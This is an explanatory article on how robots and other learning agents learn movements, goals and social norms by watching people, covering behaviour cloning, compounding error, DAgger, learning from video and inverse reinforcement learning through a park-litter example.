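# How robots and other learning agents pick up tasks and social norms by watching people

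## What a robot could learn from watching someone pick up litter

Robots and other software agents can learn by watching people. Nobody can write instructions for every situation a machine will meet in a street or a hospital, but the people already there constantly show how to do things, what those things are for, and what they expect of one another. Learning from them is difficult because a single action can teach any of these lessons, and usually nothing in it shows which one.

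A robot in a park watches a woman pick up an empty crisp packet from the grass and drop it in a bin. The robot is the learner, and the woman is the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the robot observes, whether or not she means to teach it anything.

### Five lessons from one act

A robot that watches a woman put a littered packet in a park bin might learn a sequence of movements: bend, grip, walk six steps, let go. It might learn the goal, which is to get the litter into the bin. It might conclude that the woman dislikes mess, or that the park has a social norm, meaning that people there expect one another to keep the place clean. It might also conclude that this norm applies to robots, so it should pick up the next packet itself.

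All five fit what the robot saw equally well. They come apart only when something in the scene changes.

| Lesson | The bin is missing | The wind has already blown the packet into the bin | Someone else walks past a packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her movements | The robot repeats the motions and lets go where the bin used to be | The robot bends down and grips at empty grass | No prediction about the passer-by |
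| Her goal | A robot that takes up the goal looks for another bin | Nothing is left to do | No prediction about the passer-by |
| Her taste | She takes the packet with her, or leaves it and minds | She walks on, content | No prediction: the passer-by may not care about litter |
| A norm for people here | People take their litter home, or feel that they should | Nobody has to pick anything up, but whoever dropped the packet still did wrong | The passer-by ought to pick it up, and others may disapprove if he does not |
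| A norm that binds the robot too | The robot holds on to the packet until it finds a bin | The robot has nothing to pick up, and still must not drop anything itself | If he leaves the packet, the robot picks it up |

The missing bin shows when a robot has learned only movements, and the wind shows the difference between a goal and a norm. Once the packet is in the bin, the goal is met, but a norm concerns what people did as well as how the grass now looks, and somebody dropped that packet. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz make a similar point in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* against the proposal that machines could acquire human values by inferring what people are trying to achieve. They argue that ethical appraisal involves time and counterfactuals, which simple models of behaviour leave out. A snapshot of a clean park doesn't show how the packet reached the grass, which is a matter of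 history, or whether its owner would have come back for it, which is a counterfactual.

A norm about litter would apply to the passer-by as well as the woman, whereas a taste would be hers alone. Very young children seem to grasp this distinction. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* reports that thirteen-month-old infants extend a person's preference to other objects of the same kind but not to other people. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. The children first chose the items they liked, then heard an adult or another child endorse different ones, either as what the convention required or as a personal preference. They gave up their own choice more often for a convention, and it made no difference whether an adult or a child had stated it. But they heard the convention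 in words, whereas the robot in the park only sees a woman pick up a packet.

Three lines of research are relevant to the robot's problem. Roboticists have long used demonstrations to avoid programming each movement. In the 1990s, Christopher Atkeson and Stefan Schaal recorded a person's movements in a pendulum task and used the recording to control a robot arm. Psychologists studied what children and apes learn from watching others, and whether the two differ. Computer scientists studied norms in groups of software agents. According to *Learning Sharing Behaviors with Arbitrary Numbers of Agents* (2018), this work typically measured how long a group takes to converge on a set of norms, and often assumed that the agents could tell one another whatever they needed to know. The robot in the park, by contrast, has to learn norms that existed before it arrived, and it cannot directly observe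 what people are thinking. The 2018 paper studies this situation.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

A few terms from robotics make the five lessons precise. A *state*, written *s*, is a description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot, the packet and the bin are. An *action*, *a*, is what an agent does in that state, such as stepping forward or opening its gripper. A *policy*, written π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. Under a sensible policy for the park, an agent holding a packet over a bin lets go with probability close to one.

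A *demonstration* is a stretch of someone's behaviour that a learner uses as data. It is written as a sequence of states and actions, (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …), and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, pairs each sequence with the context in which it took place. The record does not include the demonstrator's reasons. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as convenient, because engineers can collect the data without access to the demonstrator's decision-making, but it is also why one act can fit five lessons. In the textbook set-up, the demonstrator also steers the learner's own body, so the record contains the exact commands the learner will need, whereas the robot in the park only sees an arm move. Some researchers, including Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use "demonstration"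 only for records that include the actions and call the rest "observations". The wider usage, which also counts a video of the woman as a demonstration, suits a robot in a park better.

A *reward function*, *R*(*s*, *a*), is a numerical score that stands for what an agent is trying to achieve. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

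Here *V* is the value of policy π, and the expectation averages over the ways events might unfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that putting a packet in the bin scores 10 points and each step loses 1. If the bin is six steps away, carrying the packet there scores 4, which beats the 0 for leaving it. If the bin is twelve steps away, the trip scores −2, so the best policy is to leave the packet on the grass. Unlike a policy, which records what to do, a reward function records what counts as success, so a robot that has learned it can work out what to do when the park changes without seeing another demonstration.

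A robot can learn from demonstrations in two main ways. It can learn the policy directly, by predicting the demonstrator's action in each state (behaviour cloning), or it can infer a reward function that would explain the behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as the difference between asking how the expert solves a task and asking why.

### Copying the action or copying the result

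Psychologists make a similar distinction in different terms. *Social learning in humans and other animals* uses *emulation* for cases where the observer picks up only the goal that the other individual attained and finds its own way there, typically by trial and error, and *imitation* for cases where the observer also copies the sequence of actions. A robot that sucks up the packet with a vacuum hose and blows it into the bin emulates the woman, while one that bends and grips as she did imitates her. Engineers use "imitation learning" more broadly than psychologists use "imitation", since on some tasks reaching a similar result by a different path counts as success.

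In practice, it is hard to tell whether an observer has copied an action or only its result. In one well-known experiment, a block held back a chimpanzee's food. One demonstrator levered the block up with a stick, while another pushed the stick at the block through a hole. The experimenters took the observers' behaviour as evidence of imitation. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* objects that each action also had its own visible result, so an animal that copied only the result, a stick in a hole, would look the same as one that copied the action. The park example has the same flaw as a test. Picking a packet up and letting it go is by far the easiest way to get it into a bin, so an observer that copied only the result would probably make the same movements.

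One remedy is to remove the actor. In a "ghost condition", the object moves without anyone touching it, so a child sees the result but no action. *The Ghosts in the Computer* notes that children as young as seventeen months reproduce events they have seen only in this form. A gust of wind that blows the packet into the bin is a kind of ghost condition. A learner could discover from it that packets fit into bins, but could hardly learn that anyone wanted the packet there.

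Another remedy is to include a useless step in the demonstration and see who copies it. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to open a puzzle box, with an unnecessary action among the necessary ones. When the box was opaque, both copied everything. When it was transparent and they could see that the extra action did nothing, the chimpanzees dropped it but the children kept performing it. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (Whiten, Allan and colleagues, 2016) reports that adults copy useless steps too. In that study, a puzzle box was disguised as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo, and an accomplice posing as a visitor opened it using some irrelevant actions. A majority of both the children and the adults who watched repeated every irrelevant action, although nobody was teaching them and they did not know they were in an experiment.

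Apes, like people, appear to imitate at times rather than only emulate. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a study in which an experimenter switched on a light in an odd way, for instance with a foot. Chimpanzees copied the odd method when the experimenter's hands had been free but not when they had been occupied, as though the animals took the full hands to be the reason for it. A robot needs to make the same distinction, so that if the woman nudges the packet along with her foot because she is carrying a child, it doesn't learn that using a foot is part of the task.

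A step that does nothing for the task can still matter. Suppose she taps the lid of the bin twice before she drops the packet in. The taps do nothing for the litter, so a robot that copied only the result would leave them out. But they might be the custom in this park, and *Reading the Room* (2026) makes the point that a child who copies a pointless action may be treating it as socially important, which is part of becoming competent with norms. The paper puts AI agents built on language models in a comparable position. A newcomer joins a group whose norm is, say, to put a smiley face in every message, while one member also happens to write in lower case and another uses a lot of exclamation marks. The researchers count how often the newcomer picks up a quirk along with the norm or instead of it. Even with a frontier model and several designs for the part of the agent that handles norms, the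 agent's performance at following norms varied a good deal.

### Weighing the explanations

A learner that has several explanations for what it saw needs a way to shift its confidence among them. Bayes' rule is the standard one. In words: the probability of an explanation after seeing the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the explanation made that evidence. As a formula, for a hypothesis *h* and data *d*,

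$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses in play and makes the results add up to one.

Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, again with invented numbers. Either the park has a norm of picking up litter (probability 0.3), or it has none and the woman simply likes tidy grass (0.7). Under both hypotheses, she picks up the packet with probability 0.6, so when she does, the probability of a norm stays at 0.3. Now a man comes upon another packet. He picks it up with probability 0.6 if there is a norm and 0.1 if there isn't. If he picks it up, the probability of a norm rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 0.72. If he walks on, it falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.63), or 0.16. The robot learns more from the man than from the woman because the probability that he picks up the packet depends on whether there is a norm.

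The result of the arithmetic depends on the figure of 0.6, which assumes that the norm is easy to follow. In a simulation described in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a learning agent watched three experienced agents and picked up most of their norms within 300 steps, where trial-and-error methods had needed millions. But when a norm was hard to satisfy, the learner often concluded that it did not exist. A robot could make the same mistake in a park without bins, where people who disapprove of litter walk past it because they have nowhere to put it.

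A robot also needs to consider the right hypotheses. If the man, the woman and everybody else tap the lid of the bin, a robot that considers only "norm" and "personal taste" will settle on a norm, though the taps may be a habit that nobody would mind others skipping. *NormGym* (2026) tests for this mistake by taking eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had already mastered, and giving all the other agents in the environment a shared habit unrelated to the norm. The model did as well as before on most of the norms, but worse on two about forbidden doors. In one of these, it mistook the other agents' regular pauses for queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. So the model mostly wasn't just copying what it saw, but it could still mistake a shared habit for a norm.

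### Whether the norm binds the watcher

Watching people cannot settle the last of the five lessons, whether the norm also applies to robots. "People here must pick up litter" and "people and robots here must pick up litter" give the same probability to everything that people do with litter, so by Bayes' rule, watching them does not change the relative probability of the two. Seeing a park keeper scold another robot would help. Without such evidence, whether the robot *adopts* the norm, using it to guide its own actions rather than just knowing that others have it, depends on how people have built it. Malle, Rosen and colleagues argue in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* that robots which enter human societies must conform to norms because norms guide human behaviour so powerfully. That is a reason for designers to build robots that adopt norms, but a robot cannot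 learn it by watching someone pick up litter.

People seem to cross this gap without noticing. Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren (1993), in *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, staged something very close to the park scene for 173 library visitors returning to their cars. Some visitors saw an accomplice pick up a discarded fast-food bag, while others saw the accomplice just walk by. Each visitor then found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin in sight. In a car park the experimenters had littered, 38% of those who had seen the accomplice walk by dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 4% of those who had seen the bag picked up. In a clean car park, the figures were 37% and 7%. In a second study, with 137 visitors, the corresponding figures were 22% and 6.7%, and it made no detectable difference whether visitors had seen the bag picked up in the car park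 or on a path behind a wall.

The drivers behaved as if a norm applied to them, even without a bin. They didn't copy the accomplice's movement, since they kept a handbill in the car rather than lifting a bag off the ground, or adopt the goal of getting that bag off the ground. The groups were small, with about thirty people per condition in the first study, but the gap between conditions is wide. A more serious limit for anyone who wants to build a robot is that the drivers already knew that people disapprove of littering. Reno and colleagues describe the accomplice's act as drawing the drivers' attention to an injunctive norm (what people approve of, as distinct from what most people do). The experiment therefore shows that one act can remind people of a norm they already hold, but leaves open whether it could teach one to a newcomer.

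A machine that has learned a norm also needs an explicit reason to follow it. The learner in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* complied with the norms it inferred because the researchers had given it a large penalty for violating them. Without that penalty, it could have held the same beliefs about everyone else's norms and had no reason to follow them.

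## Copying the behaviour

The movements of the woman with the crisp packet take less interpretation than anything else a robot could learn from her. The robot only has to predict what she will do next and do the same, without working out what she wants or what other people expect of her.

### From a recording to a policy

Behaviour cloning treats this as a prediction problem, like labelling photographs. In the easy case, the woman steers the robot's own arm by remote control. Engineers split the recording into pairs (*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) of a situation and the action she took in it. One pair might contain a camera image showing the packet 20 centimetres from the gripper and the command that moved the gripper 2 centimetres forward.

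The engineers then choose a family of possible policies, usually a neural network whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training searches for the parameters that predict her actions best. A common measure of how badly a policy predicts is the log loss, added up over all the pairs:

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

A pair adds little to the loss if the policy gave a high probability to what she did (0.11 for a probability of 0.9) and a lot if it gave a low one (4.6 for a probability of 0.01). Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the total. For a command that can take any value in a range, such as a joint angle, engineers often use the squared distance between the predicted command and hers as the loss instead. After training, the robot repeatedly takes a camera image and carries out the command that the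 policy gives for it.

Nobody has to define litter, bins or success. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives this as a main attraction of imitation learning, since it is often easy to demonstrate a grasp but hard to write a reward function that leads to one.

### Why small mistakes add up

A robot's mistake changes what it sees next, whereas mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect the next one a program sees. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre too early and the packet slips away. The person who demonstrated the task never fumbled, so the recording doesn't show this situation. The robot's prediction is now little better than a guess, so another mistake is likely, and that one may take it even further from anything in the recording. Roboticists call this *compounding error*.

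The classical worst case takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that in the situations the woman herself reaches, the policy picks a wrong action with average probability ε. The task takes *T* steps, and each step that goes wrong costs at most 1. The chance that the robot makes any mistake while it is still on her path is then at most *T*ε. Once it has left her path, every remaining step may go wrong, at a cost of at most *T*. Multiplying the two gives

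$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$$

where *J* is the expected total cost, π̂ is the copy and π* is the woman's own policy. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.1 and the damage at most 100, so the expected extra cost is at most 10. A policy gets that far only if its mistakes come right at the start. If they are equally likely at every step, the same reasoning gives about 5. Either way, a task twice as long can cost roughly four times as much. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that there are problems on which the cost really does grow this fast.

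They also show the effect in a video game. A person steered a kart round a track that floats in space, and a simple learner predicted the joystick position from a shrunken image of the screen. Recording more laps did not make the learner fall off less often, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. In a second game, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, and the learners got stuck right up against obstacles, where the expert had never been.

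### Asking the demonstrator again

One remedy for recordings that leave out the robot's own mistakes is to add them. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning, then lets the cloned policy act for itself while the engineers record the situations it gets into. The expert says what she would have done in each situation, and the engineers add her answers to all the earlier data and retrain the policy. Then the cycle repeats. A litter robot that fumbled the packet in the first round would be trained for the second on data that included the woman's advice on fumbled packets, such as to open the gripper, back off and try again.

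The bound improves to *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If she can correct the mistake at once, *u* = 1, and the bound on the extra cost in the example falls from 10 to 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

That comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. The ε in the new formula is the error rate in situations the robot reaches, including the awkward ones, so it may be harder to keep at 0.001. The full guarantee also contains a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task but could easily exceed 0.1 on a short one. And if a mistake can't be corrected, as when the packet blows into the pond, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. Still, after 15 rounds of one lap each in the kart game, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution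 in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

DAgger needs an expert who will answer questions round after round, which is a drawback for a robot in a park. The woman with the crisp packet may not even know that a robot is learning from her. So it matters a good deal how well a robot can do from recordings alone.

### How far recordings alone can go

For tasks in which every step counts, an older analysis had the number of demonstrations a robot needs growing with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues prove that with the log loss the number grows only in proportion to the length, under three conditions: the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the robot uses one set of parameters throughout the task, and the candidate policies include the demonstrator's. In some other settings, the robot needs far more demonstrations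 than the older analysis suggests.

Their proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that the copy and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a run, and *R* the most a whole run can gain or lose. The copy's average score is then at most *R*ρ below the demonstrator's. Training with log loss keeps ρ below a bound that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and does not depend on the length of a run. In a 100-step task with *R* = 100 and ρ = 0.01, the average scores differ by at most 1.

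The earlier arithmetic still holds. A copy that errs once in a thousand steps may disagree with the woman in as many as one run in ten, and the loss is then up to 10 again. The difference is in how quickly more data reduce the disagreements. Under the same three conditions, the paper proves that DAgger and other methods that question the expert cannot always do better. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's performance relative to the available reward did not fall as runs got longer. But when a demonstrator's actions vary, as people's do, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the run's length.

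The guarantee is also harder to apply to robots, because it relies on the copy choosing exactly the demonstrator's action most of the time. That is reasonable when the action is pressing a button or not, but no robot reproduces a joint angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that in this case the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrator moves smoothly and the machine tends to settle by itself after a disturbance.

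The proof relies on two different machines that can produce indistinguishable demonstrations, even though the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. A learner that imitates closely has to settle on some corrections, and on one of the machines these will magnify its errors. The paper also tests a system built to be difficult in this way, where sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy. This is a worst case, but the simulated walker in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also had continuous commands, and the policies that learned to control it by imitation did not get worse on longer runs.

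Roboticists already use two techniques that help keep errors from compounding when a robot copies an expert. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of commands and the robot carries them all out before it takes in new observations. The other is to disturb the robot's motion at random while the expert is steering it, so that the recording includes her corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially if the robot settles by itself, as an arm does when a built-in controller holds it to the commanded position. If the robot doesn't settle by itself, the random disturbances prevent this growth without further input from the expert.

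A robot can do better by looking less often, and this seems to be because it reacts less to the immediate effects of its own errors. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances to go wrong. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on that, because a policy that simply acts on a delayed view of the situation gets the same theoretical benefit.

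Nobody can nudge the woman in the park, but if a gust of wind snatched the packet from her fingers, the robot would still see how she recovers. Mistakes in her own choices pose a different problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies learners that have access only to a corrupted version of the expert's policy. In that setting, learning from recordings suffers from an exponential dependence on the length of the task, which learning with feedback on the robot's own attempts can avoid. The paper's experiments used synthetic and language tasks rather than robots.

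### When the robot can only watch

So far the woman has been steering the robot's arm. When she picks up the packet with her own hand, the robot gets a series of images but no commands *a*ᵢ, so it cannot form the pairs (*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ). The images also don't show how hard she pressed, which matters for a half-full drinks can.

Even a complete record of how a person's muscles move during a task would not be enough for a robot to copy her, because their bodies differ. She has five fingers on each hand and bends at the waist, while the robot may have a two-jawed gripper on a wheeled base. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (Canh, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch between teacher and learner as the *correspondence problem*. The robot has to find movements of its own body that correspond to hers and recognise a situation that looks different through its own cameras. Engineers can avoid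 the problem by having a person guide the robot's arm by hand or steer it remotely, but that takes hours of skilled work for each task, while videos of people are plentiful.

One way round the missing commands is to infer them from successive frames. The robot first moves about by itself and records what it saw, what command it gave and what it saw next. From this it learns a function *g* that estimates the command from the images before and after:

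$$\hat a_t = g(o_t, o_{t+1})$$

where *o* stands for an image. Given a video without commands, the robot can use *g* to fill them in and then clone the behaviour as before. This works well if the video shows a similar robot. If it shows a woman's arm, *g* has no experience of anything like it, and there may be no command that would make the robot move as she did.

A second way is to follow only the demonstrator's hands and the things they touch. The system of Canh and colleagues subtracts each video frame from the next to find where something has changed, picks out the objects in contact with a hand, and names them using a model trained on images and text. A separate part classifies the action. The result is a short command such as "place apple on plate". The robot then learns its own way of carrying out such commands by trial and error, with rewards for approaching the object and lining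 up with it and penalties for collisions.

The system classified 89.97% of actions correctly, and the robot succeeded 87.5% of the time on average across four basic actions (reach, pick, move and put). Psychologists would call this emulation rather than imitation, because the robot copies the result but not the demonstrator's technique. This avoids the correspondence problem, but a command of a few words leaves out everything the demonstrator did besides moving the object.

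The third way is to train one model on human videos and robot recordings together, so that it learns how the two relate.

### A skill from one video

*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this third route with a two-armed robot that attempts a new task after seeing one video of a person doing it. The first stage of training used 193,462 robot recordings from 229 tasks. The researchers paired recordings of the same task, and the model learned to follow one while predicting what the robot saw and did in the other. The second stage added 5,847 videos of people, each paired with robot recordings of the same task.

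When the robot sees a new video, its model makes three predictions in turn. A person and a robot work at different speeds, so the model first estimates how far through the task the robot is and finds the matching stretch of the video. It then predicts what the robot's own cameras would show if the robot did what comes next. Finally, it works out the commands that would produce those images. This last step resembles inferring actions from successive frames, but the frames now show the robot's arm instead of a person's, so the model has already dealt with much of the correspondence problem.

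The researchers tried the robot on 50 tasks that required skills absent from its training, with 20 attempts at each and the objects in random positions. On the subset of tasks used to compare methods, it succeeded 62% of the time, 43 percentage points more than the best of the other methods that learn from one video. The closest competitor, a model that the researchers had trained further on 50 remote-controlled demonstrations of each task, reached 56%, but preparing it took four to five hours per task, against an average of 29 seconds for the video. After the extra training, that model kept only 43% of its performance on earlier tasks, while the video-driven robot kept nearly all of its own because its parameters never change.

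How the model uses the video matters more than whether it has one. When the researchers gave it the whole video at once, success was 21%. Giving it only the part from the same elapsed time raised this to 29%, and choosing the part by progress through the task raised it to 45%. Success reached 62% when the video also determined which future moments the model learned to predict. In another test, a person moved an object while the robot was working, and success dropped by only nine points. This suggests the robot could often recover from situations that the video didn't show, where simple cloning fails.

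The 29 seconds do not include the robot recordings the method also relies on, and the robot did worse with a much smaller share of those recordings. All the tests used one type of robot, and the researchers had to rebuild one of the competing methods themselves because its code is not public. The six-point lead over the further-trained model is modest. More importantly, unlike in the park, somebody made each video to show the robot one particular task, and the robot can receive a written instruction with it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a household robot might one day learn skills by watching the people it lives with, but they did not test that.

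### How well watching works across methods

Research groups tend to use their own robots and tasks, so their success rates are hard to compare. *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common test called RoboReel. Six people performed ten tabletop tasks while cameras filmed them from the front, both sides and a helmet, which produced 2,000 demonstrations. The researchers then made a simulated copy of the table and its objects, in which a robot arm attempts the same tasks.

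The strongest methods overall were versions of π₀.₅, a large pretrained model for controlling robots, which the researchers adapted to take frames of human video as input. The table gives success rates for the version that focuses on key moments in the video. The clutter consists of objects unrelated to the task.

| Task | No clutter | Clutter in training and testing | Clutter in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
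| Close a drawer | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Push a cube | 100% | 22% | 32% |
| Press a toaster button | 88% | 57% | 27% |
| Put toys in a basket | 22% | 3% | 18% |
| Stack three cups | 8% | 8% | 12% |

Putting toys in a basket is the task most like clearing a park, and the robot failed at it nearly four times out of five, even on a tidy table. The task has several stages, and a failure at any one ruins the attempt. Stacking cups also requires precision. These results are worse than the 62% from one video, even though RoboReel supplies training data for the tasks it tests. But the robots, the tasks and the amount of earlier training all differ, and Gu and colleagues did not try HOST, so the two figures do not show which approach is better.

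RoboReel allows a comparison of different ways to turn video into action. Converting the video into a written instruction usually lost information. When the task was to put a bowl on a plate, π₀.₅ succeeded 2% of the time with instructions that another model had written from the video, and 47% of the time with frames from the video itself. Another language-based method succeeded 71% of the time on the same task, but it relied on ready-made pick-and-place movements that could use the objects' exact positions. A method that tracked points on the hand did well at pushing a cube and closing a drawer, but badly at anything that needed a grasp. A gripper can follow the path of a hand fairly easily, but it can't easily copy the position of five fingers round a bowl.

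To check the simulation results, the researchers repeated three of the tasks with two of the models on a real robot. The real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.92, but this is based on only six pairs of numbers. In all ten tasks, a program can check the end state, such as whether toys are in a basket. A high score therefore shows that the robot can produce the same result as the person, but not whether it learned anything else about how she behaved.

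### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also predict the recordings very well while relying on the wrong cue. Suppose a friend walks beside the woman with a rubbish sack and opens it whenever she starts to bend. In the recordings, an open sack and a bending woman nearly always appear together, so a cloned policy may learn to bend when the sack is open, even though the friend opens the sack because the woman is bending. Relying on a cue that accompanies an action without causing it is called *causal confusion*.

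Suppose a recording has 100 frames. The woman bends for ten frames in a row, and the sack opens one frame after she bends and closes one frame after she straightens. The rule "bend when the sack is open" is wrong in only two frames, so it is 98% accurate and the mistake is easy to miss. But when the robot goes out with the friend, the friend waits for the robot to bend while the robot waits for the sack to open, so neither acts and the packet is left on the grass.

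The same thing can happen when nobody else is present. If the policy receives the robot's previous action as an input, it can predict most frames correctly by repeating that action, because people who are walking usually keep walking. A robot that always repeats its previous action never starts to bend.

More recordings of the same two people would not help, because they would contain the same coincidence. Cropping the friend out of the frame might help, because the policy would then have to rely on the packet. The surest remedy is a situation in which the cue and the cause don't occur together. DAgger tends to produce one, because the robot gets stuck in front of a packet when the sack is closed, and the woman, when asked, says that it should bend. A robot that can only watch has to wait until the friend is absent.

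### What a perfect copy would lack

Even if the robot overcame all these difficulties and gave each action the same probability as the woman does in every situation she has ever met, it would still have no information about why she acts. This is a strength in the theory of cloning, because the bounds that Ross and colleagues give hold for any cost function whose costs per step lie between 0 and 1. The robot can therefore perform nearly as well as the woman without knowing what she is trying to achieve. But the copy would be the same whatever her goal, so it offers no help once the robot's circumstances differ from hers.

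Suppose she picks up packets but leaves broken glass. A robot that copies her perfectly will leave the glass too. She may be leaving it because it would cut her hand, in which case a robot with a steel gripper could safely pick it up for her. Or the park keeper may have asked everyone not to touch glass until he has found out who is smashing bottles, in which case the robot should also leave it alone. Both explanations fit the recordings and lead to the same cloned policy. To choose between them, the robot would have to infer her goal from what she does.

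## Inferring the goal and deciding whether to adopt it

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring a goal from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward function and a machine searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour, such as a woman picking up packets and leaving broken glass, and searches for a reward function on which that behaviour scores well.

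In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls how he came to the idea. In 1997, he and two colleagues who studied animal movement thought of training simulated insects to move like real ones, but did not know what reward to use. While walking to the supermarket, Russell noticed that the slope and uneven paving were changing his gait. He realised that they had the problem backwards, because they already had the behaviour and needed to find the reward. Economists had worked on a similar problem since the late 1970s.

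A learned reward can guide a robot where a copied policy fails. Russell's example is Pieter Abbeel's work with model helicopters, which expert pilots can fly through loops and spirals. Replaying a pilot's control movements works badly because conditions in the air never repeat exactly. Abbeel's method instead inferred the path the pilot was aiming for. The helicopter then flew that path better than the pilot, because a human reacts more slowly and constantly corrects small mistakes.

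The same reasoning applies to the broken glass. Suppose the woman values a path free of glass at 3, the effort of picking the glass up at −1, and the cut she would get at −5. Picking it up would score −3, so she leaves it. A robot that has learned these values, and knows that glass doesn't cut steel, can work out that the score would be 2 if it picked up the glass instead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Andrew Ng and Russell, who published early algorithms for the problem in 2000, also argued that a reward function often describes behaviour far more briefly than a policy does.

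### Demonstrators who sometimes slip

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally, which a person in a park is unlikely to do for long. If the woman walks past one packet because her phone is ringing, the robot has to reject every reward function that makes picking up packets worthwhile.

Most later work assumes that people choose well most of the time, and that they slip more often when little is at stake. In this *noisily rational* model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

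$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect if she takes action *a* in state *s* and carries on from there. The number β sets how reliably she chooses the better action. Many papers call such a person *Boltzmann-rational* because the formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

Suppose that picking up the packet costs the woman 1 in effort. On one hypothesis, a clean path is worth 3 to her, so picking up the packet has a value of 2. On the other, a clean path is worth nothing to her, so the value is −1. Walking past has a value of 0 either way. With β = 1, the probability that she picks up the packet is

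$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}} \approx 0.88 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{0}} \approx 0.27$$

If the robot thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77, that she cares about the path. If she picks up a second packet, this rises to 0.91. If she walks past the second one instead, it falls to 0.35, below the initial 0.5, because a woman who cares would rarely leave a packet, and one who doesn't would still pick one up about a quarter of the time.

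The robot also has to assume a value for β. At β = 0, she acts at random, so her actions reveal nothing about what she wants. If β is very large, she almost always takes the better action. She would pick up the packet whether a clean path was worth 3 or 1.5 to her, since both exceed the effort, so the robot can't tell how much she cares. With β = 1, she picks it up with probability 0.88 or 0.62, so the robot can estimate how much she cares from how often she does it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) varied this assumption in simulations where the demonstrator was trying to teach the robot. The robot did best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality.

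A real park has too many possible states for a learner to give each one its own reward. Engineers therefore describe a state by a few *features*, such as the number of packets on the path, and give each feature a weight. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, most algorithms then alternate between two steps. They work out how someone with the current weights would behave, and adjust the weights to explain the demonstrations better. For the commonest version of the noisily rational model, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, gives the direction of the adjustment as

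$$\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta) = \bar{F}_{\text{dem}} - \bar{F}_{\theta}$$

where θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the log-probability of the demonstrations and *F* for the features added up over a whole walk. The first term is the demonstrator's average total, and the second is the average total that the model predicts with the current weights. If the woman bins eight packets per walk and the model predicts five, the learner raises the weight on binned packets until the two figures match.

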